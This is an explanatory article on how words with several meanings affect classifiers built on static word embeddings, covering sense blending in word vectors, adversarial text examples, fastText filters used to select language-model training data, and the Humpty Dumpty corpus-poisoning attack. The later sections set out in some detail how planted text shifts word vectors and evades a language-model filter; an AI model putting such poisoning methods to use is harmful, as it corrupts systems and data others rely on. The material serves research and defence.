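# How words with several meanings can mislead text classifiers built on static word embeddings

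## Word senses, static word vectors and the classifiers that use them

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as spam or not spam, or abusive or harmless. Many classifiers first turn each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A static word embedding is a fixed table of these vectors, so a word gets the same vector in every sentence. This long-established design takes little computation, and the best-known methods for making such a table are word2vec, GloVe and fastText. Most common words have more than one meaning, but the table has only one vector for each word. "Sick" means ill in a doctor's note and excellent in a comment on a skateboarding video, and the classifier uses the same vector for both. A writer who knows this can choose words that readers understand in one sense but the classifier scores according to another.

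### One spelling, several senses

A word sense is one of the distinct meanings of a word, as a dictionary would list them. Linguists distinguish polysemy, where the senses are related (the mouth of an animal, the mouth of a river), from homonymy, where two unrelated words share a form (the stalk of a plant, to stalk a person). Dictionary makers usually list related senses under one headword and give homonyms separate, numbered entries. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. Most people would call the bank that lends money and the bank of a river homonyms, but the financial word came through Italian from a Germanic word related to the one for the riverbank.

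A classifier built on static word embeddings looks up each word by its spelling, so all senses of a word share one vector, whether they are related, as with "mouth", or unrelated, as with "stalk". Pronunciation makes no difference either, so the tear in an eye and the tear in a sheet of paper share a vector, while "see" and "sea" have separate ones. If the software lowercases the text first, "Polish" and "polish" also share a vector. Here, "polysemy" therefore means any case of one written word having several meanings, including homonyms. Mixing related senses may still do less harm than mixing unrelated ones, since related senses often appear in similar contexts.

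### How a word gets its vector

The methods all rest on the idea that a word's meaning can be partly inferred from the words around it. word2vec, a set of training methods from Google, applies this idea by training vectors to predict words. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) proposed two versions in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the four words on either side of a missing word, and training adjusts the vectors until the average predicts that word well. The skip-gram model instead predicts the neighbours from the word. Mikolov and colleagues trained on a Google News collection of about six billion words (counting repeats) and kept the million most frequent words as the vocabulary.

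A second paper from the same group made the training cheaper, and its formula shows what ends up in a vector. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, give each word two vectors: $v_t$ for its role as the word in the middle, and $v'_t$ for its role as somebody else's neighbour. For every pair of a word $t$ and a neighbour $c$ in the corpus, training tries to increase

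$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $n_1, \dots, n_k$ are words drawn at random as noise, 5 to 20 for a small corpus and as few as 2 to 5 for a large one. The first term pulls $v_t$ towards the vectors of words that appeared near it, and the second pushes it away from those of the random words. Over a whole corpus, these small steps make the vector a summary of the contexts in which the word appears. The formula does not depend on what $t$ meant in a particular sentence, so the botanical and criminal uses of "stalk" both update the same row, and the finished vector blends them.

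GloVe, a method from Stanford, counts first and fits afterwards. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, go through the corpus once and record $X_{ij}$, the number of times word $j$ occurs near word $i$. Their example is "ice" and "steam". In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. "Water" (1.36) and "fashion" (0.96) come out close to 1, because one goes with both words and the other with neither. The ratios thus pick out what distinguishes the two words. To carry this into vectors, GloVe looks for $u_i$ and $\tilde u_j$, with a correction term for each word, such that

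$$u_i \cdot \tilde u_j + b_i + \tilde b_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

GloVe fits word vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. It gives less weight to pairs that rarely occur together, and the weight stops growing at 100 joint occurrences. Pennington and colleagues show that skip-gram's training objective, once its repeated terms are grouped, depends on the same table. Each row of the table counts all the neighbours of a spelling, regardless of which sense they occurred with.

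fastText, from Facebook, changes the unit. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, build a word's vector out of vectors for the short strings of letters inside it, so that even a word absent from the training corpus gets one. *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (2017) gives a version of the formula: the word's own vector plus the average of the vectors of its letter strings, in practice strings of three to six characters. This helps with rare and misspelled words. It does nothing for ambiguous ones, because the same letters still produce the same vector.

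To compare two vectors $a$ and $b$, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths do not affect it. A high cosine indicates that two words occur in similar contexts, though people often take it to mean that the words are synonyms. For example, the vectors for "France" and "Italy" are close together, but the words have different meanings.

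### From word vectors to a label

The simplest classifier one can put on top of such a table averages the vectors and draws a line. Take a text of $n$ words with vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The averaging classifier computes

$$\text{score} = w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right) + b$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a single number, both learned from labelled texts. A score above zero means one label, a score below zero the other.

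Because the formula is linear, $w$ can move inside the sum. The score is then $b$ plus the average of the numbers $w \cdot v_i$, each of which depends only on one word and not on its context. For example, suppose "the" and "was" have the value 0, "soup" 0.2 and "awful" −2.2, and that $b$ is 0.1. The values in "The soup was awful" average −0.5, so the sentence scores −0.4 and is classified as a negative review. "Awful was the soup" gets the same score, because word order doesn't affect the average.

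Zolotov and Kung (2017), in *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier*, proved the general version by algebra alone. With $m$ labels, a matrix replaces $w$, and they show that an equivalent classifier always exists in which each word has $m$ fixed numbers, one per label. A small adjustment reduces this to $m-1$. With two labels, such a classifier therefore keeps only one number for each word, however long the original vectors were.

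The name fastText covers both letter-based word vectors and a classifier of this kind in the same library. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) describes the classifier, which learns its word vectors and linear rule together from the labelled texts. A word's vector then reflects the labels of the texts it appeared in, whereas a word2vec vector reflects the word's neighbours in a general corpus. The prevailing sense of a word can therefore differ between the two. For example, "sick" in a classifier trained on music reviews need not resemble "sick" in a table made from news.

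Joulin and colleagues also let the classifier treat pairs of adjacent words, called bigrams, as extra units with their own vectors. This raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points on their sentiment datasets, for instance from 55.8% to 60.2% on the harder of two sets of Amazon reviews. Bigrams let the classifier take some context into account, because "sick beat" can have a value that differs from the sum of the values of "sick" and "beat". However, they capture only the context of neighbouring words, and only for pairs that occurred in the training texts. Zolotov and Kung leave bigrams out of their proof, but the same algebra works if each pair is counted as another word with a fixed value.

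These classifiers are attractive because they are fast. On the easier, two-label Amazon task, one pass over the training data took fastText 10 seconds on an ordinary processor with 20 threads, while a 29-layer convolutional network needed 7 hours on a graphics card. FastText reached 94.6% accuracy and the deep network 95.7%.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, describe an adversarial example as an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If a classifier $F$ gives the right label $y$ for an input $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ such that $F(x+\delta) \neq y$. They also require the change to be imperceptible to human eyes. This condition suits images, where every pixel can shift by an amount nobody notices, but it suits text badly because a reader can see any word that has changed.

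For text, the condition that matters is instead that human readers still give the altered text its original label. In an example from Alzantot and colleagues (2018), which Huq and Pervin reprint, a film review complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", and the classifier labels it negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack changes "terrible" to "horrific" for the acting and plot and to "horrifying" for the choice of actors, and it also changes a couple of neutral words. The classifier then labels the review positive with 59.8% confidence. Any reader would still consider it negative, so the example is valid. If the attacker had written "brilliant" instead, the classifier's label would also have flipped, but readers would have judged the review positive too, so the example would not be valid.

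Validity therefore depends on how people read the text, and the reliable way to establish it is to ask them. Replacing a word with a listed synonym does not guarantee validity, because the synonym may belong to a sense the word did not have in that sentence. If a writer composes a text from scratch, there is no original label, and the fair comparison is between the classifier's label and the one the intended readers would give.

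In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send texts and read the outputs. The difference is small for a plain averaging classifier. An attacker who can see the scores can submit a single word to get its value plus $b$, and repeating this over a dictionary recovers almost everything the classifier contains. If the service returns only a label, this takes more queries and some care. These conclusions follow from the formula, not from experiments. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. With only two labels, these goals are the same.

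Huq and Pervin sort attacks by whether they alter characters, words, whole sentences or some mixture. Character attacks are the crudest. In 2017 Hosseini showed that inserting a dot or a space in an abusive word, or swapping two of its letters, lowered the toxicity score from Perspective, a comment-scoring service by Google and Jigsaw. fastText's letter strings offer only partial protection against such changes. Changing a letter at the end of a long word leaves most of its strings intact, but swapping two letters in the middle of a short word alters nearly all of them. An attack through word senses works at the word level and leaves the spelling intact, so a spell-checker has nothing to correct and the embedding table returns the correct row.

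### Where static classifiers still run

Language models that read whole sentences have replaced static vectors in much of language processing, but the best-documented current use of static vectors is in making those language models. Developers collect billions of web pages and need to discard most of them, and they commonly use a fastText classifier to do so.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes a widely copied filter of this kind from DataComp-LM, a benchmark for assembling training data. The filter is a fastText classifier trained to tell good text from ordinary web text. The good examples were synthetic instructions and answers, along with popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The ordinary examples were drawn at random from the web. The filter scores each page by how closely it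 resembles the good examples and keeps the highest-scoring pages.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, follows that recipe with some additions and uses three fastText classifiers. One identifies the language of each page, another sorts pages into 24 topics, and the third scores quality. The topic and quality classifiers ran over 9.7 billion documents. The team already had topic classifiers built on transformers, which read words in context, and distilled them into fastText (trained the small model to imitate the large ones) to save time. Both the topic and quality classifiers are on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, so an attacker could get white-box access by downloading them.

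The time this saves is clearest in a smaller project. In *MoganBert-TR*, Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026) set out to remove gambling pages, advertising and search-engine bait from Turkish web text. fastText trained on about 6,000 graded documents reached 54% accuracy. A Turkish BERT, a transformer, got 70.7% of the grades exactly right but processed only 96.5 documents a second. They therefore had BERT make some 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained fastText on those. The resulting model agreed with BERT on 94.4% of a fresh batch and processed about 8,880 documents a second. At those rates, a collection the size of Olmo 3's would take the fastText model under two weeks and BERT more than three years, each on one machine. This is only a rough guide, because the hardware and the documents differ. The paper's phrase "no loss of accuracy" is generous, because the 94.4% measures agreement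 with BERT, which makes mistakes itself.

Other pipelines also use fastText. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) cites its efficiency at scale and tolerance of varied vocabulary as reasons for choosing it. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic language model, keeps fastText's default settings except that it raises the longest run of words that gets its own vector from one to three. By default, then, fastText uses single words without context.

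The recorded mistakes of these filters have little to do with word senses. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) suggests that a filter trained with the DataComp-LM recipe may have learned to treat news articles as low quality because its examples of good text were mostly questions and answers. A single word also has little influence on how a filter scores a long web page. Each word in a thousand-word text contributes a thousandth of the average vector, compared with a tenth in a ten-word comment.

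Static vectors can also be made by compressing larger models. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) explains that Model2Vec, a popular tool, feeds each word of a vocabulary by itself into a transformer and stores the output as that word's vector. The transformer is then no longer needed, and encoding a sentence means looking up the stored vectors and pooling them. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) builds on a Model2Vec table of 30,000 entries that takes up 32 megabytes. It is meant to respond in under five milliseconds, which its developers consider out of reach for transformers under heavy load without special hardware. *StaRSE* (2026), which presents a compact encoder for Russian, gives a similar reason for using static models, which remain attractive where processor time, memory or indexing cost is the limit. Although the transformer can use context, the stored vectors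 cannot, because the transformer processed each word alone.

Spam filters and moderation systems that run on static vectors today are harder to document. The cost and benchmark scores of these small models make such use plausible, particularly on cheap hardware or at very high volume, but the public record does not confirm it. The filters with solid documentation sort training data, where few people have tried to hide one meaning behind another.

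## How one vector blends several meanings

Word2vec and GloVe pool all the contexts of a spelling in one row, which leaves open how much of the row each sense contributes. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, derived a simple answer. Imagine that someone had gone through the training corpus by hand, marked every "sick" as meaning either ill or excellent, and trained a separate vector for each sense. The vector of plain, unmarked "sick" is then approximately a weighted sum of the two:

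$$v_{\text{sick}} \approx \alpha\, v_{\text{ill}} + \beta\, v_{\text{excellent}}$$

The sense weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of the word's occurrences that have each meaning. If a corpus contains 900 uses of "sick" meaning ill and 100 meaning excellent, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The word's dominant sense is its most frequent one in the corpus, in this case ill.

### A word's vector and its average context

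The derivation starts from a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point in a text there is a topic, represented by a vector $c$, which Arora and colleagues call the discourse vector. The model draws $c$ at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix that describes which topics are common. It then produces a window of $n$ words, each chosen independently with probability

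$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c \cdot v_w)}{Z_c}$$

so a word is likely when its vector points the same way as the topic. The term $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation also needs an assumption about it, namely that $Z_c \approx Z \exp(\lVert c \rVert^2)$ for some constant $Z$. That is plausible if the word vectors point in all directions about equally.

Write $\bar v_s$ for the average of the word vectors in a window $s$. Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 of the paper gives a word's vector as a linear function of its average context:

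$$v_w \approx A \, \mathbb{E}[\,\bar v_s \mid w \in s\,]$$

Averaging $\bar v_s$ over every window that contains $w$ and multiplying the average by the matrix $A$ gives approximately $w$'s own vector. The same matrix works for every word.

The proof estimates the topic from the word alone, then from the whole window, and equates the two. Given only that $w$ occurred, Bayes' rule combines the probability of $w$ with the Gaussian for $c$ and yields another Gaussian, whose mean is

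$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid w] \approx (\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)^{-1} v_w$$

Given all $n$ words of the window, the same calculation yields

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid s] \approx n\,(\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1}\, \bar v_s$$

The assumption about $Z_c$ contributes a factor $\exp(-\lVert c \rVert^2)$ for each observed word, which is why one formula has a 2 and the other a $2n$. By the law of total expectation, the expected topic given $w$ equals the expected topic given the window, averaged over all windows that contain $w$. Setting the two sides equal and solving for $v_w$ gives the theorem, with

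$$A = n(\Sigma^{-1} + 2I)(\Sigma^{-1} + 2nI)^{-1}$$

The matrix $A$ is needed because common words like "the" and "with" weigh heavily in a raw average of contexts. In coordinates where $\Sigma$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda$, $A$ multiplies each direction by $(n + 2n\lambda)/(1 + 2n\lambda)$. This factor is close to $n$ for rare topics and close to 1 for very common ones, so the common directions shrink relative to the rest. For example, Arora and colleagues grouped the contexts of the word "access" into clusters, and the words nearest the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they multiplied the centre by $A$, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

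They also tested the theorem on GloVe vectors. Using windows of 20 words from Wikipedia, they fitted $A$ on two thirds of the vocabulary and predicted the vectors of the remaining third from their contexts. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with 250,000 paragraphs and 0.96 with a million. Without $A$, the average similarity was about 0.58.

### Why the weights are shares of occurrences

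Once a word's vector is a linear function of its average context, the blend follows in one step. Call the average context of "sick" in its ill sense $m_{\text{ill}}$ and in its excellent sense $m_{\text{exc}}$. In the example, nine windows in ten come from the ill sense, so the average over all windows is $0.9\, m_{\text{ill}} + 0.1\, m_{\text{exc}}$. Multiplying by $A$ gives

$$v_{\text{sick}} \approx A(0.9\, m_{\text{ill}} + 0.1\, m_{\text{exc}}) = 0.9\, A m_{\text{ill}} + 0.1\, A m_{\text{exc}} \approx 0.9\, v_{\text{ill}} + 0.1\, v_{\text{excellent}}$$

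Theorem 2 is the general version. If the two senses occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, the weights are

$$\alpha = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + f_2}, \qquad \beta = \frac{f_2}{f_1 + f_2}$$

and the gap between the learned vector and the blend shrinks to zero as the corpus grows. The proof samples windows that contain the word. With enough of them, the proportion from each sense settles at its share of occurrences, and the average within each sense settles at that sense's vector. The theorem also assumes that the vectors of all other words stay fixed while the sense vectors are trained.

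Suppose the vector for "sick" blends its ill and excellent senses with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the two sense vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, which real ones need not be, the blend has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the ill sense and 0.11 with the excellent sense. A program that compares vectors would treat "sick" almost entirely as a word about illness.

### Testing the blend on trained vectors

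Marking word senses by hand across a whole corpus takes too much labour, so Arora and colleagues created ambiguous words artificially. They trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced every occurrence of either word in a pair with a single made-up token, called a pseudoword. If "lawsuit" and "pigment" become the same pseudoword, it has two known senses, and the original vectors of "lawsuit" and "pigment" serve as the sense vectors. The researchers then trained a vector for each pseudoword, keeping the vectors of unaffected words fixed, and compared it with the blend that the theorem predicts.

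The table gives the average cosine similarity between the trained and predicted vectors. It also gives the relative error, which is the squared distance between them divided by the squared length of the predicted vector. SN is an embedding method similar to GloVe, from the same research group.

| Pairs merged | GloVe: cosine | GloVe: error | SN: cosine | SN: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
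| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With 30,000 pairs, pseudowords replace about 90% of the vocabulary, so most of a pseudoword's neighbours are also pseudowords and the original vectors are no longer a fair reference. A cosine above 0.7 is still far above chance, since two random vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles. For word2vec, Arora and colleagues retrained all the vectors from scratch and aligned them with the old ones, which gave cosines of 0.86 to 0.92 and errors of 0.20 to 0.32.

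The direction of the vector fits the prediction better than its length does. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.91 would have a relative error of about 0.18, and GloVe's was 0.29 even with only ten pairs. The test may also overstate the accuracy of the exact weights. Word frequencies are very uneven, so in many random pairs one word must be far more common than the other, and the merged vector would lie close to the more common word's vector under almost any reasonable weighting. The published averages combine these pairs with pairs of similar frequency. Randomly paired words also behave like homonyms, so the test has little bearing on related senses, such as the two senses of "mouth".

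Arora and colleagues also tested real ambiguous words from SemEval 2010, a shared evaluation for language software. For each sense of a word, they took the definition and example sentences in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English. They averaged the vectors of the words in these texts, giving common words less weight, and multiplied the result by $A$ to get an approximate sense vector. If the theorem holds, the word's own vector should lie close to the space of all vectors that can be made by adding multiples of its sense vectors. The average cosine of the angle between the word's vector and that space was 0.72 for GloVe, 0.73 for skip-gram and 0.76 for SN. For a random vector and three random sense vectors in 300 dimensions, it would be about 0.1.

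This supports the claim that a word's vector is a sum of sense vectors, but it does not test the weights, because any combination of the sense vectors would pass. A cosine of 0.72 also leaves about half of the vector's squared length outside the space and unexplained, though some of that comes from using rough sense vectors, each made from one paragraph of dictionary text.

Hauer, Luan and Kondrak (2018), in *You Shall Know the Most Frequent Sense by the Company it Keeps*, assumed that frequent senses carry more weight in a word's vector, and used this to guess each word's dominant sense without labelled data. Their program picked the sense whose vector was closest to the word's own vector, to the average vector of its frequent companions, and to the vector of its usual French translation. On ambiguous nouns in a corpus with hand-labelled senses, it was right 48.8% of the time, against 26.0%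 for a random choice. Because the program combined three clues, this result is only weak evidence about the word vector itself. A method that compared companions through WordNet, without any vectors, was right 58.5% of the time.

### Recovering the senses from the blend

If a word's vector is a sum of sense vectors, it should be possible to recover those sense vectors. One word's vector is not enough, because it can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues solved this by decomposing the vectors of all words together. The clothing sense of "tie" should have a vector close to those of "shoe" and "jacket", so a single direction could represent clothing in all three words' vectors.

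They looked for a set of $m$ unit vectors $A_1, \dots, A_m$ such that every word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them:

$$v_w = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_{w,j} A_j + \eta_w, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_{w,j} \text{ different from zero}$$

The procedure makes the total squared error, measured over the terms $\eta_w$, as small as it can. This technique, called sparse coding, came from neuroscience and image processing. The best settings were $k = 5$ and about 2,000 unit vectors, which Arora and colleagues call atoms of discourse. There are far fewer atoms than words, so many words have to share each atom. The researchers discarded about 100 atoms that had no clear meaning.

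The words closest to an atom show what it represents. For "tie", the procedure found atoms near "trousers, blouse, waistcoat", near "season, teams, winning", near "scoreline, goalless, equaliser" and near "wires, cables, wiring". The fifth atom, near "operatic, soprano, mezzo", was a mistake. For "spring", it found atoms for the season, car suspension, flowers and streams, plus one about humid weather. Arora and colleagues note that the last atom or two are often wrong.

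Allowing more than five atoms per word did not help. The squares of a word's coefficients add up to roughly the squared length of its vector, so each extra atom gets a smaller coefficient, and small coefficients are hard to tell from noise. A rare sense also has a small coefficient. If the "excellent" sense contributes a tenth of the vector for "sick", sparse coding may miss it or mistake it for noise.

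To measure how well the atoms match real senses, Arora and colleagues devised a test they call the police lineup. They took 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total and had college students describe each sense with eight related words from dictionaries. One sense of "bat" was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The program was given a word and 20 such descriptions, some for that word and the rest for other words, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to it. When it chose four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who had learned English as a foreign language for seven to ten years did about as well. With GloVe vectors instead of SN, both of the program's figures fell by a few points.

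The program could not rely on atoms alone, because 2,000 is far below the number of senses in WordNet. Khodak, Risteski and colleagues (2017) ran into the same limit in *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*, when they used the method to build French and Russian versions of WordNet. Beyond a few thousand atoms, the senses became repetitive, so the researchers added a step that collects a small group of words close to both the word and the atom in each pair. This let them separate Fox News, the television channel, from 20th Century Fox, the film company.

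### Where the model is only approximate

The model is a poor description of how people write because it ignores grammar and word order and assumes that a whole window has one topic. The proof of Theorem 2 also has a gap. If the "ill" and "excellent" senses of "sick" were separate words in the model, the probability of writing "sick" would be a sum of two exponentials, which no single vector in the formula for $\Pr[w \mid c]$ can reproduce exactly. The proof applies the averaging rule to the ambiguous word anyway.

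Another reason to doubt the exact weights is that GloVe fits vectors to the logarithm of co-occurrence counts. Suppose "beat" appears near "sick" only when "sick" means excellent. If the excellent sense had its own token, "beat" would have the same count with that token as it has with "sick", and only the correction term for word frequency would differ. Since "sick" is ten times as common as its excellent sense, that term lowers the product of the two vectors by about $\log 10$, or 2.3. A strong association with a product of 5 would fall to 2.7. With a weight of 0.1, and no association between "beat" and illness, it would fall to 0.5. This rough calculation suggests that a rare sense keeps more influence than its share of occurrences, but it assumes that GloVe meets its target for every pair of words, which vectors of a few hundred numbers cannot quite do. Arora and colleagues later mention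 ignoring "low-order terms involving the logarithm" in the theorem, although the theorem as printed contains no logarithm.

Measurements on real senses show the same pattern. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) built a corpus of 550 million words from Wikipedia, where links show what a noun refers to, such as a food or an organisation for "apple". They trained ordinary word vectors and separate vectors for each sense on this corpus. They then trained classifiers to predict from a word's vector which of 34 categories, such as food or organisation, the word could belong to. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

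With 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and a small neural network as the classifier, the ordinary vectors scored 0.787. Sums of the sense vectors weighted by frequency, as in Theorem 2, scored only 0.752, while equally weighted sums scored 0.832. The ordinary vectors thus held more usable information about a word's senses than the frequency-weighted sums, but less than the equally weighted ones. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also found that single vectors represent frequent senses well and rare ones poorly, so frequent senses still dominate the blend even if the weights in Theorem 2 are wrong.

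The lengths of the sense vectors may explain part of the gap. *On the Curious Case of $\ell_2$ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports that the squared length of a static sense vector grows in proportion to the logarithm of the sense's frequency. A rare sense therefore contributes less to the blended vector both because its own vector is shorter and because its weight is smaller.

Frequency also affects the vectors of whole words. Wilson and Schakel (2015) showed this in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, using edited copies of Wikipedia. They replaced each occurrence of a word such as "squad" with one of several numbered tokens, chosen at random so that each token was about half as frequent as the one before. Although all the tokens had practically the same contexts, word2vec's continuous bag-of-words model gave the more frequent ones longer vectors, and the vectors' direction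 changed gradually as frequency fell. A word's vector therefore depends partly on how common the word is, which the theorem leaves out.

The result also applies only to vectors learned from neighbouring words. A fastText classifier that learns its vectors from labelled texts combines the uses of an ambiguous word into one vector in a similar way, but Theorem 2 does not give the weights in that case.

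### Changing the sense weights by editing the corpus

If the sense weights depend on how often each sense occurs, anyone who can add text to the corpus can change them. If an attacker adds 500 more uses of "sick" meaning excellent, the corpus will have 900 uses meaning ill and 600 meaning excellent, and the weights will become 0.6 and 0.4. With perpendicular sense vectors, as before, the word's cosine similarity to the excellent sense rises from 0.11 to 0.55, and to the ill sense it falls from 0.99 to 0.83. A classifier built on these vectors would then score "sick" differently in every text, including those the attacker did not alter.

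An even split would take 800 planted uses. The number needed also grows with the word's frequency, so a word with 100,000 uses in the same proportions would need 50,000 planted uses to reach 0.4. Someone who could delete text instead would have to remove 750 of the 900 ill uses to get the same 0.6 and 0.4, so planting takes fewer changes as long as the rare sense stays below half.

These figures are calculated from the theorem, so they share its weaknesses. Wilson and Schakel came close to testing the principle directly in another experiment, in which they mixed a word's real contexts with random ones in varying proportions. As the share of random contexts rose, the word's vector moved smoothly from its original position towards a short vector at right angles to the original. Added contexts therefore shift a vector gradually, roughly as a blend would.

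### How "Humpty Dumpty" chooses the text to plant

*Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a deliberate attack called corpus poisoning. The victim trains word vectors on a large public corpus such as Wikipedia or Twitter, where outsiders can add text and nobody checks it closely. The attacker adds sequences of up to 11 words and has no access to the victim's software, the programs that later use the vectors, or the texts those programs process. The paper measures the size of an attack by the number of added sequences or the number of times the attack repeats any single word, whichever is larger.

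An attacker may want to make a source word $s$ one of the nearest neighbours of a target word $t$, or to move $s$ closer to one group of words and further from another. Planting sentences that use $s$ like $t$ would probably work, but Schuster and colleagues wanted to add as little text as possible, so they needed a formula that links the corpus to the distance between two vectors.

One critique rejects the formulas from random-walk models of text, including those by Arora and colleagues. These models assume that low-dimensional vectors reproduce the co-occurrence statistics, so it is no surprise that such vectors also satisfy GloVe and word2vec. The formulas also miss words that have similar neighbours but rarely occur together. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia, "terrible" is among the three words closest to "horrible", but it ranks only 3,675th when words are ordered by how much more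 often than chance they occur near "horrible". This criticism concerns formulas for the distance between two words, so it does not directly refute the claim that a word's vector blends its meanings, but the proof of that claim starts from a model of the same kind.

Schuster and colleagues instead estimated closeness directly from co-occurrence counts. One part of the estimate measures how often $s$ and $t$ appear together, adjusted for how common each word is, and the other measures how similar their lists of neighbours are. The average of the two worked best for GloVe, and neighbour similarity alone worked best for skip-gram.

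The attack program then considers raising the co-occurrence count of $s$ with each word in the dictionary by various small amounts, and chooses the increase that brings $s$ closest to $t$ relative to the amount of text added. It repeats this thousands of times, until $s$ is close enough to $t$ or the budget runs out. Next, it turns the counts into text. To make $s$ and $t$ occur together, it writes sequences containing just those two words. To give them similar neighbours, it writes 11-word sequences with $s$ in the middle and five chosen words on each side. These sequences are obviously ungrammatical. For GloVe, finding the counts took 3.5 minutes per pair of words on average.

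To test the attack, Schuster and colleagues picked 100 pairs of words at random from the 100,000 most common in Wikipedia and tried to move one word of each pair (the source) towards the other (the target). Before the attack, the source word was typically around the 192,000th closest neighbour of its target in GloVe. After 1,250 additions per pair, the median rank was 2, and 72 of the 100 source words were among their target's ten closest neighbours. The attack was less effective on skip-gram, where the same number of additions gave a median rank of 37 and twice as many gave 10.

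The attacker did not need the victim's full corpus. When the attacker planned from a random tenth of Wikipedia and both sides used GloVe, the median rank was still 2. The attack was much weaker when it was planned against skip-gram and used on GloVe, with a median rank of 110 and 11 words in the top ten, though that is still a large move from 192,000.

### Effects on programs that use the vectors

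Schuster and colleagues also attacked three kinds of software that rely on word vectors. One was a résumé search engine that expands each query with the closest neighbours of its words. The attacker puts a meaningless string in a résumé, for example as a Twitter handle, and plants text that makes the string a neighbour of a term recruiters search for, such as "iOS" or "devops". For GloVe, 94% of the attacks with the larger safety margin made the string its target's closest neighbour, using an average of 661 planted sequences. When the search engine added one neighbour per query word, the median rank of the attacker's résumé rose from 88th to first for queries containing only the target word, and from 103rd to sixth for complete queries.

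Made-up strings are an easy target because every occurrence of a new string comes from the attacker, so the planted sense has a weight of 1 in the blend and no older sense dilutes it. The same holds for their attack on word-for-word translation, where the attacker makes up an English word and tries to have it translated into a chosen word of another language. The attack succeeded for 72% of the correctly translated test words in Spanish, 58% in Italian and 51% in German.

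The third target was named entity recognition, in which software labels the names in a text as people, places, companies and so on. One version of this attack changes words that already have a meaning, so it is the closest to moving "sick" from one sense to another. Schuster and colleagues took about 65 company names from Twitter and planted text that pulled each towards place names and away from other companies. Before the attack, a recogniser that used only word vectors correctly labelled 5 of the names as companies and mislabelled 4 as places. After the strongest attack, which added up to half as many new uses of a name as it already had, those figures were 1 and 22. For a recogniser that also used spelling and context, they went from 12 and 4 to 6 and 19. Smaller additions, up to a fortieth of a name's existing uses, had almost no effect.

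The opposite attack made an invented company name more recognisable. With 2,500 additions, the recogniser based on vectors alone identified 18 companies by that name's vector, up from none, and the fuller one identified 25, up from 7. Schuster and colleagues showed that planted contexts change the vectors of existing words enough to alter the labels another program assigns, but they did not test classifiers that label whole texts or try to strengthen a rare dictionary sense of an ordinary word.

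### Defences and later attacks

Schuster and colleagues expect that watching for words that suddenly become more frequent would fail as a defence. New words often appear and spread quickly on Twitter, and the attack adds most existing words only a few times each. In the résumé experiments, the target word's count rose by at most 13%.

A better defence relies on the planted strings not being sentences. Schuster and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how improbable each line was and discarded the most improbable ones. On Twitter text, this removed 80% of the planted sequences and 20% of the genuine tweets. The attacker can respond by making the sequences look more natural. Inserting "and" between the words helps somewhat, but building each sequence from five-word runs that already occur in the corpus works better. Against a filter that discarded the less probable half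 of all tweets, this version still brought the made-up word to a median rank of 2. Removing 80% of these sequences would have meant discarding 70% of the genuine corpus.

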